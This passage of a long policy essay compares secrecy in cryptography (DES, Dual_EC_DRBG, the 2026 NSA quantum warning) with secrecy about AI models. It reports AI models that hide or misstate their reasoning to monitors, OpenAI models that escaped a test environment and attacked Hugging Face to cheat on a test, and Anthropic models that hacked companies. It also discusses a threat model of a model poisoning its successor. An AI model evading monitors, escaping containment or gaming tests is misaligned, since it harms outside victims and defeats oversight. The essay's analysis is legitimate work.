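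In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested similar reviews for other subjects, including lasers, computer hardware and crop projections. A foreign government might learn something useful from any of these, but it might also do so from most applied science.

### How outsiders became qualified

Without waiting to see how voluntary review would work, cryptographers held the first of their annual conferences in Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded an international association soon afterward. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stayed silent in 1977. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

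Cryptography could grow into an open field because it needs no plutonium or test range. A graduate student with a computer can propose a cipher, and a rival on another continent can break it and publish the attack. Readers can then check the attack themselves without knowing who either researcher is or whether a government trusts them. Banks and software companies also needed encryption, so a cryptographer could have a good career without a security clearance.

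In 1997 the government invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new standard cipher. They submitted fifteen candidates and spent about two years attacking one another's work in public, and in 2000 officials picked a Belgian design. Many of the people best able to judge it had learned cryptography from the kind of papers Inman had worried about.

Inman was probably right that openness would reduce the intelligence the agency could collect, because phones now come with strong encryption. Outsiders can't tell how much it lost, since a list of the messages it failed to read would be among its most sensitive secrets. The benefit to everyone who banks or shops online is much easier to see.

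### The secret tables in DES

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, began looking for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM supplied one, the NSA evaluated it at the bureau's request, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Outsiders worried about its key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages, which was only 56 bits long. They also worried about eight tables of numbers at the center of the cipher. The NSA had been involved in designing the tables, and IBM kept the design principles secret at the NSA's request. Critics suspected the NSA had planted a weakness that only it could use. A Senate inquiry cleared the NSA of tampering in 1978 but published only a summary, so critics had little to check.

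The tables turned out to be unusually good. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and DES resisted it much better than most of its contemporaries. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. His team had known of the method in 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it, but had kept quiet because the NSA feared that people would use it against other ciphers. Thomas Johnson wrote in an internal agency history, since declassified, that the NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the tables.

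According to the same history, the agency also tried to weaken the key by shortening it from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise cut that number by a factor of 256. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day, which officials disputed. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days.

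The critics were therefore right about the key, whose length was public, but wrong about the tables because their purpose was secret. The agency had a good reason to keep the method secret, and did so for sixteen years. Meanwhile, designers who did not know about the method kept producing ciphers that it could break, including one that Japan's national telephone company published in 1987.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

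Computers make keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approved four methods of generating such numbers. The NSA had promoted one of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was slow and relied on fixed numbers whose origin nobody explained.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose those numbers could have kept a matching secret that would let them predict the output. They did not accuse anyone of doing so and had no way to find out whether anyone had. NIST kept the method in its standard, and RSA Security, whose software many other companies built into their products, kept it as the default.

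In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made the method the default. The company denied knowingly weakening its products. The evidence of a back door is strong but remains circumstantial because nobody has publicly produced the matching secret.

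Others besides the NSA could exploit the backdoor. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks found that an intruder had tampered with its software. Outside researchers worked out that the intruder had replaced the fixed number in Juniper's version of the generator, apparently to take over the backdoor.

To an outsider, DES and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG looked much the same. Both contained unexplained numbers that the NSA had influenced, and the agency vouched for both. The NSA had acted in good faith on the DES tables but not on the generator, so outsiders could not safely judge one by the other. By 2007 outsiders were skilled enough to show that the generator could contain a back door, which hardly anyone outside government could have done thirty years earlier. Even so, companies stopped using it only after a leak.

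### The warning of December 2, 2026

For years governments had been planning to replace much of the encryption on the internet because a large quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break it. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics. At the start of October, the NSA (2026) announced new measures to protect national security systems from quantum computers. On December 2 it told the owners, operators and suppliers of those systems to speed up the switch immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces that announcement, which gave a second reason for the switch, that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use."

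The NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said the same day that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Eight large technology companies backed the call to migrate. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said after an NSA briefing that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). His organization has the expertise to test such a claim, but the public can't tell whether it did so or relied on the briefing.

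Two days earlier, Anthropic had openly published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Otto presented the NSA's warning as a response to those papers. This was a reasonable guess, since the papers were the only relevant findings available to the public, but it was wrong. It could also have done harm by giving readers a reason to distrust the standards the government was urging them to adopt.

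On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that corrected the mistake. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly reported the findings to the government and that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

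They named no algorithm. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

### The reported pause

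Reports that the government asked companies to stop this research rely on anonymous sources. On December 3 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt the research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the companies nor the agency had confirmed or denied this by the next day, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The joint statement of December 5 did not mention a pause.

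VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Reuters, however, in an article published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited sources who said that all three leading companies had paused, that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and that Google's had come to a virtual standstill in November. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The reporters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

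According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA said on December 8 that it was not slowing AI and disputed the reports of a requested pause. Its on-the-record denial deserves weight, and so does the separate reporting by several news organizations. The two may conflict less than they seem to, since officials could ask for a halt to one line of research without considering that slowing AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, neither confirmed nor denied a pause, but said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when."

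### Acting without the evidence

Most organizations can follow the government's advice without knowing what the companies found, because they already had to replace the same systems. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and new purchases for national security systems had to meet the post-quantum rules from January 1, 2027. The secret findings mainly changed how quickly to act. If the findings turn out less serious than officials think, an organization that moved early will have paid sooner than necessary for something it needed anyway.

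The advice is also easier to trust because the recommended replacement is public. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG had to trust unexplained numbers in the product they were adopting. In 2026 the flaw in the old cryptography is unexplained, but anyone can examine the new standards. Cryptographers from many countries designed and attacked them in an open competition that ran for years before NIST published the first ones in 2024. Anthropic's lattice papers were part of the same open process. The company described no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two main standards over the long run. Outside experts could read the papers and decide whether they agreed.

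The first steps require no secret knowledge either. The NSA told organizations to list where they use the affected kinds of encryption, which a hospital can begin doing without learning any mathematics. It also told them to update what they can and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update.

Deciding what to replace first is harder. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said officials had briefed him but he could not yet give all the details. He told people to assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer working from the published advice, inferred that the most widely used elliptic curves were probably much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might be good enough for a while. Tsai quotes both. Prince's advice is safer for a company that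 can afford to replace everything at once. A small utility that can replace only half its equipment this year needs to know whether Valsorda's inference is right, which he can't confirm from the published advice.

The NSA told its audience to move immediately, while the head of Britain's cyber agency recommended "a measured approach" for most users. This may only reflect the different needs of military networks and ordinary offices, but anyone in between has to decide how quickly to move without seeing the evidence.

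### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside the companies can measure how close the danger is. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is consistent with their statement that there is no immediate threat, but "enough" could mean a month on one company's computers or more computing power than the world will have for a decade, and the difference matters to anyone whose secrets must last.

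The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly," but nobody can confirm this without the dates of discovery. They also say they found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that other laboratories could find them too, but outsiders don't know whether both companies found the same ones or used similar methods. Outsiders also can't tell whether the NSA, which breaks codes as well as making them, already knew. Whitehouse called the discovery new, and the NSA gave up opportunities to spy on people by urging them to abandon the weak systems. This counts against the suspicion that the agency is protecting a back door, though its past promotion of Dual_EC_DRBG makes the evidence less reassuring.

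Cryptographers in 2026 are far better qualified than those who worried about DES, but they lack the companies' unreleased models. Biham and Shamir needed no special access to discover what IBM had kept secret. The recent weaknesses came from work with unreleased models, some of which the government reviews in private. An independent mathematician might still find one of these weaknesses, perhaps with a public model, but the companies say they are making their models less likely to help with that.

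### Goldwasser and the case for delay

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that officials should not confuse caution about publishing with a slowdown in research. Writing while the companies' findings were still secret, she accepts that researchers must responsibly handle discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, and she welcomes coordination with national security agencies. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried and failed to break it, and if experts stop trying, that trust will rest on old evidence. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption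 products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

The case for withholding the methods is strong, and Goldwasser largely accepts it. Banks, hospitals and governments will need years to move to new encryption, and a published method would help attackers immediately. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later. Better encryption can't protect messages they already have, but each further year of secrecy about the methods helps keep those messages private.

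A pause in the research itself is harder to justify. The best argument for one is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would leave fewer results to steal. Goldwasser's point that rivals will make similar discoveries anyway does not fully answer this concern, because theft could give rivals those discoveries a year sooner, and defenders would have used that year to replace much of the vulnerable equipment.

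However, a pause also stops the people who would warn the defenders. While their researchers are idle, the companies will not find a worse weakness, if one exists, or discover a flaw in the new standards before everyone has moved to them. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese AI models are about 90 days behind American ones. That estimate is for models in general, and the gap may be wider or narrower in cryptography. But if it is roughly right, a pause of several months could let a foreign laboratory find the next weakness first, and it would have no reason to tell anyone. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

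The clearance proposal could outlast any pause. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Geo News describes the plan as potentially the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. Many of the AI companies' experts are foreign, and one source told Reuters that some of them might lose permission to read their own work once it was classified. The same can happen to a private inventor under the Atomic Energy Act. These experts could no longer tell their colleagues whether the government's warnings were right, even though they would understand the mathematics as well as anyone in the government.

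## AI companies' case for withholding research and models

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company worried that people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published the method and a small version of the model, then released larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. It released the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of any. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had built a comparable model, using the published method and about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

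When OpenAI made GPT-4 available to the public in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. Readers could not tell from the report whether OpenAI would have withheld the same details for safety alone.

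### Internal models in late 2026

By late 2026 companies were also limiting who could use their best models. In November, Anthropic released one model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

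Anthropic and OpenAI also use internal models that they have not released. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that these are far more powerful than the companies' public models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. According to these people, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. The models are hard to contain in tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

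This is good evidence that the debate is real but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because the sources are anonymous and nobody outside the companies can test what they describe. Neither company offered internal use as a solution. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Weights, methods, capabilities and safety evidence

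A company cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and a skilled user can train away the model's safeguards. This makes the irreversibility argument very strong for the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Keeping weights private also restricts outsiders less than other kinds of secrecy do, because they can still test the model's behavior by using it, if the company lets them.

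The main reasons to hide training methods are theft and racing. A rival that learns a method can train its own model without the safeguards, and a developer that sees its lead shrinking may cut back on safety work to stay ahead. Methods also have commercial value, since they are expensive to discover and cheap to copy. A company hides a method in the same way whether its motive is profit or safety, and its employees may not need to decide which motive is theirs.

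The best reason to hide a capability is that rivals try harder once they know something is possible, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. But AI companies reveal many capabilities of their internal models when the news is good. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and OpenAI has publicized proofs from an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so these proofs are real evidence of what the models can do, but the companies choose which results to publicize.

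Safety evidence includes test results, accident records and estimates of how often safeguards fail. A full account of a failed safeguard could show an attacker how to get past it. Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Both risks are good reasons to withhold the exact questions and prompts.

### Aschenbrenner's case for state-grade secrecy

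Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for guarding AI like a military secret in his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He expected companies to build AI as capable as people within a few years, perhaps by 2027, and thought the companies' security was about as good as a typical start-up's.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the fact that a finished model is a single large file. If China stole a model that could do AI research just as such models were starting to improve on one another, it could immediately run thousands of copies and begin improving them, even if it had been far behind the day before. Both countries would then have to race, and neither could stop for safety problems. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would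 give it none. On this view, secrecy protects everyone from a careless race, including people who do not care which country wins.

He considered protecting the methods even more urgent than protecting the weights, because companies were already developing the ones that future models would use. He estimated that stealing them could help China as much as ten times more computing power. He wrote that thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He thought companies could keep their methods secret if they tried, because some trading firms do so with methods that an employee could explain in an hour.

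But he did not think companies could keep out a determined foreign government without help. They can't imprison people for leaking, and they lack the experience of agencies such as the NSA. He proposed data centers with no connection to outside networks, secure rooms for researchers, security clearances, constant monitoring, strict compartmentalization and less freedom to leave. He answered the objection that this would slow research by arguing that the country would be much better off working at 90 percent of full speed and keeping its results than working at full speed and losing them all. A company that accepted the delay alone would fall behind its competitors, so he wanted all of them to accept it together.

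AI companies clearly face a threat of theft. The NSA said in December 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" their models, research and people, as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. It is less certain how much secrecy would achieve. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they could defend their methods, but by late 2026 the best Chinese model with public weights was only months behind the best public American one. Perhaps spies took the methods, as he had warned. Chinese researchers may also have discovered many of them independently, or trained their models on the answers of American ones, which American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing in September 2026. Securing the weights would not prevent independent discovery or stop a rival from learning from a product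 that anyone can use. An outsider would need to know what spies had taken and what Chinese laboratories had worked out alone to judge which explanation matters most, and neither government is likely to publish that.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about excessive government secrecy, reached a similar conclusion in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He would classify the most dangerous models and the methods for building them as state secrets, require clearances for the people who work on them, and leave low-risk models almost entirely unregulated. This is narrower than Restricted Data, which covers a whole subject. However, he would define a high-risk model partly by how well it can plan and make decisions on its own, and ordinary models keep getting better at both. Unless someone regularly raised the threshold, the secret category would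 grow every year without anyone deciding to expand it. Arnold would have company executives, security officials and independent computer scientists set the threshold. The first two groups are incumbents, and he does not mention judges, legislators or members of the public.

### Hiding methods and hiding evidence of risk

Most of these reasons justify withholding methods much better than they justify withholding evidence of risk. A company can report that a safeguard failed in three of a hundred attempts without publishing the prompts that defeated it. Learning that a model cheated on a test doesn't help a thief build the model. The race between companies might even be a reason to publish bad news, since a rival that learns a new technique made a model hard to control has reason to be careful with that technique.

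A company cannot always publish a finding about a model without revealing information it wants to withhold. An explanation of why a model learned to cheat may reveal how the company trained it, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment may describe how to do the experiment. The company can publish the result and withhold the details, but readers then have to trust its summary.

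Executives also have a commercial motive to hide evidence of risk, because bad results can drive away customers and delay a product. The public has no reason to accept that as a justification, but executives can always cite the danger of disclosure instead, and outsiders who have not seen the results cannot tell when the danger is an excuse. Ajeya Cotra states the general principle in the title of *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

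The companies do publish a good deal. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack, after breaking out of the environment where the company was testing them, in order to cheat on the test. OpenAI later published a technical report showing that its monitoring had failed to flag their activity, and acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Anthropic also admitted that its models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes both cases. The disclosures were embarrassing, and neither company had to reveal a training method to make them. But in OpenAI's case the victim had already announced the attack, so outsiders can learn little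 from these disclosures about how the companies handle incidents that nobody else notices.

A published safety test can also be accurate but cover the wrong version of a model. Alan Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and may run without their safeguards. A buyer who reads the safety report for a public model learns about the version with safeguards on. The company's own researchers may be using a stronger version with safeguards off, which is the version that escaped.

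*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted risk report that Anthropic released in August. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). If a company runs twenty tests and publishes only the fifteen that its model passed, an expert could repeat all fifteen, find every result correct and never learn that the model had failed the other five.

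### Patel's 90-day rule

In November 2026 Amodei outlined principles for AI legislation, including limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of models does most of the work of creating the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. One of his suggestions is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one.

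In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a company should have to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Under his proposal, the company could still take the time to install safeguards before the release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research to keep foreign rivals from using it for that purpose.

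Patel argues that the most dangerous use of a model is building its successor. A model secretly working against its developers could poison the next model's training data or leave it a way to escape. If the company's monitors cannot catch the current model helping a stranger make a weapon, he doubts they would catch it doing either of these things. So he thinks a company that considers a model too dangerous for the public should also consider it too dangerous to use for building a successor. A week earlier, in *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton had proposed a similar rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development.

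The best reply is that the public and a company's staff pose different risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million would try to make a weapon with a model's help, and that safeguards stop 99 percent of them. If the model had 100 million users, about 100 would try and one would get help. A company with 5,000 employees would probably have no such person on its staff. The company could then reasonably keep the model from the public and use it internally, even if the model were completely loyal to its developers. It could also monitor its employees much more closely than it could monitor 100 million users.

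This reply works when the danger comes from users but not when it comes from the model, because a model that deceives its developers is at least as dangerous inside the company as outside. Mills's sources described danger from the model, including models that are hard to contain and give false accounts of their reasoning. Internal use allows closer supervision, but the companies would also have to apply it, and in the 2026 incidents they had turned off important safeguards. Patel's argument is therefore strongest against the models that employees now say are too dangerous to release. To answer him, a company has to say whether it means danger from users or from the model, which it could do without revealing how the model works.

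The 90 days might not show much about safety, however. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of the essay convincing but doubts that a trouble-free public release would be good evidence that a model can safely build its successor. Patel's exception adds to this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, the public cannot observe how the model behaves when it does that research. Users would find many other faults and get a realistic idea of what the model can do, which is useful but a different kind of evidence.

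Release would also help rivals. A foreign company can collect millions of a model's ordinary answers and train its own model on them, even if the original refuses research questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that new AI capabilities could be especially frightening if closed American models did not have a large lead. Patel's rule would make it harder to maintain such a lead in secret. Part of the lost lead would come from Amodei's waiting period rather than Patel's amendment, since any wait gives rivals time to catch up unless they wait too.

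### Secret review by the government

The government also keeps secrets about AI companies' models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework, explicitly not a licensing requirement, under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

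VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had disclosed and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is not clear why officials keep it hidden. He does not identify his sources or the models, or give the reasons for the rejections. He approves of the arrangement because the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill to test advanced models.

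Officials have good reasons to keep parts of their model reviews secret. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon may contain Restricted Data or reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows how to exploit. Those reasons do not apply to the number of models the government has examined, how many it rejected, or the general standard it applied, because publishing those facts would not help anyone design a weapon.

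When officials keep their decisions about AI models secret, the public can't tell why an expected model never appeared. The company may have found it unsafe, the government may have blocked it, or it may have been too expensive to run. As with nuclear information, new developers have to guess at limits that established companies can learn from officials, which gives those companies an advantage even if every rejection was correct. Voters also can't judge whether officials are too strict or too lenient if they never hear about the decisions.

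### Comparison with the born-secret rule

Like Restricted Data, an internal AI model is secret by default. It stays inside the company until someone decides to release it. In most other respects, its secrecy is weaker than that of Restricted Data.

| | Nuclear weapon design | AI models and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the secrecy | An act of Congress | Company choice, with some government pressure |
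| People it binds | Everyone, including independent inventors | Mainly staff, contractors and business partners |
| Penalty for disclosure | Up to life in prison | Dismissal, a lawsuit, or prosecution for stealing trade secrets |
| Reason for it | Danger | Danger, theft, racing and profit |
| Where experts can work | A few government-funded laboratories | Several rival companies, universities and open-weight developers |
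| How it ends | Officials declassify it | A company releases it, or someone else finds it and publishes |

The most important difference is for independent inventors. A student can generally publish a company's training method if she works it out herself, but she could not safely publish a warhead design she worked out the same way. Outsiders can match a company's model to prove that its secret is less valuable than the company thinks, as the Brown researchers did with GPT-2 without needing permission. The Atomic Energy Act might apply if a model's answers contained weapon designs, but it does not cover AI methods in general.

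AI companies choose what to keep secret, so a chief executive can publish a method tomorrow without asking another department to agree. But this freedom also makes secrecy harder to end in some ways, because no law requires the company to review its secrets, publish them after a set number of years or consider a request from a member of the public. Nuclear officials must at least keep Restricted Data under review.

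When a company has both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, the secrecy can last longer than the danger. If a method turns out to be harmless, nuclear officials lose their legal reason to hide it, while a company can still keep it secret indefinitely for commercial reasons. This is ordinary for a business, but it becomes a problem when the company also asks the public to trust its judgment about a catastrophe, because the evidence for that judgment is in the same files as the trade secrets.

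Staff who change jobs spread the knowledge. California, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Researchers still have to protect trade secrets, but they take their skill and general understanding with them. An AI researcher who falls out with her employer can usually find similar work elsewhere, whereas a weapon designer who loses her clearance can no longer work in her profession. More than two dozen people described the companies' internal debates to Mills, which suggests that AI companies control their staff less tightly than the weapons laboratories did. However, many researchers who leave one leading company join another, so the knowledge can circulate among those companies without reaching anyone else.

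Aschenbrenner's and Arnold's proposals would remove several of these differences. Clearances would let the government decide who may work in the field, and compartments would stop researchers from checking one another's claims. Limits on leaving would keep dissenters from taking their skills to a rival. These measures might be worthwhile if theft would start a reckless race. But the United States would be adopting the parts of nuclear secrecy that made it hardest for outsiders to judge whether the secrecy was warranted, in an industry where the incumbents also have a financial interest in the answer. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies, which can be true even if the fear is justified.

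### Delay or disqualification

Outsiders have so far caught up with the public models fairly quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a public closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. When China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because nobody had released a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Using a different measure, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general lag at about four months.

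On these figures, secrecy delays outsiders by a few months but does not disqualify them. A university researcher can download a model about as capable as the best from a few months earlier, look inside it, remove its safeguards and see what it does. Physicists outside the government had no such access to warheads. A company that exaggerates a danger also risks being found out when a comparable open model appears.

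These measurements leave out internal models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Brinton estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From late February to late September 2026, the models most employees could use were about five points ahead of the public ones on a capability index. Mozilla reports that eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may not use the same scale, correspond to about four months. If the scales are comparable, Anthropic's staff were roughly two and a half months ahead of its customers, and an outsider who relies on open weights would be five or six months behind the staff. This estimate is rough and leaves out any model that only a few employees could use.

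Catching up is also less useful in AI than in physics. A physicist who works out how a hydrogen bomb functions learns the same laws of nature that government designers rely on. A researcher who studies Kimi can show that models of that strength are able to deceive their monitors, but not whether Claude does so, because the two companies trained their models differently. Necula (2026), in *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, complains that outside safety researchers know least about the systems that matter most. He wants companies to try independent researchers' methods on their own models and routinely report the results.

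Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Preparing a model for release takes work that does nothing to improve the next one, such as building safeguards, settling legal questions and teaching the model to make slides. Releases could also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, and a company that hopes to reach superintelligence first has less reason to care about this year's sales. Patel, in a passage quoted by AdamYedidia, cites a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, the investment fund that Aschenbrenner founded. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70 percent of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These estimates suggest that serving customers already takes the smaller share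 of Anthropic's computing power.

The gap could come to matter more even if it stayed the same length. Mozilla finds that the length of the tasks closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks about 4.6 times as long. What outsiders knew about the older models would then be a much poorer guide to the newer ones.

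A delay of a few months does little damage if decisions can wait or be reversed. Recursive self-improvement could remove both conditions. Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every two months, each with the help of the last, while outsiders are six months behind. By the time outsiders could show that one generation had a dangerous flaw, the company would have built three more, any of which might have inherited it. The outsiders would be as competent as ever and would eventually see most of the evidence, but too late to influence those decisions, much like the readers who first saw the advice against the hydrogen bomb in 1974.

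## Ways to let outsiders judge dangerous secrets

Oppenheimer's advisory committee could read the secrets it needed and disagree with senior officials, but it could not publish anything. To predict whether another reviewer will be more useful to outsiders, it helps to ask who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer may see and publish, and when the secrecy ends.

### High fences around narrow areas

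In 1995 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification Policy and Practice*. It recommended "high fences around narrow areas," meaning strict protection for a small, sharply defined set of facts and little or none for the rest. A short list is easier to protect than a long one, and outsiders can tell roughly what is missing. But only people who know the secrets can decide which facts to protect.

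The Manhattan Project had tried to draw such a line fifty years earlier. Henry Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman wrote tests for what the government's 1945 public history of the project could include. According to Quist, one test was whether fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover the information within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This test is unusually good because it judges a secret's value by the work it saves a rival, and because someone could actually try it. The Livermore team later designed an atomic bomb with about a fifth of the effort the test allowed, though it had a weapons laboratory's help, and Smyth's rules kept bomb construction out of the history in any case.

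Tolman then chaired the seven scientists who drafted the first declassification policy. They listed eight reasons to release information and three to withhold it. The reasons to withhold it were military security, the American position in international talks, and the risk to the government's patents, so even the first policy protected property as well as safety.

Two people read each document, the director of a project organization and an expert the director chose, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreement. All these reviewers were insiders, yet in August 1946 the senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information," and that trying to keep them secret even for a year or two did not serve the country. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. That share may overstate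 how willing they were to release documents, since laboratories had little reason to submit papers that were sure to be rejected.

### Deadlines for release

Since President Clinton's 1995 order, the rules for ordinary secrets have required agencies to declassify most historically valuable records automatically after twenty-five years. Agencies can claim exemptions, but officials who want longer secrecy have to ask for it, which is the reverse of the born-secret rule.

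Restricted Data has no such deadline, and its exemption also slows the release of other records. In 1998 and 1999, Congress worried that agencies rushing to meet the deadline were releasing nuclear secrets by mistake, so it made them search old files page by page unless the files were highly unlikely to contain nuclear information. By 2006, according to the National Security Archive, the Energy Department had spent $22 million surveying more than 200 million pages and had withdrawn 6,640, about one page in 30,000, at roughly $3,300 per page withdrawn. If one of those pages held a usable weapon design, the search was worth the money. But the Archive also found that the government was blacking out Cold War missile numbers that defense secretaries had once announced in public.

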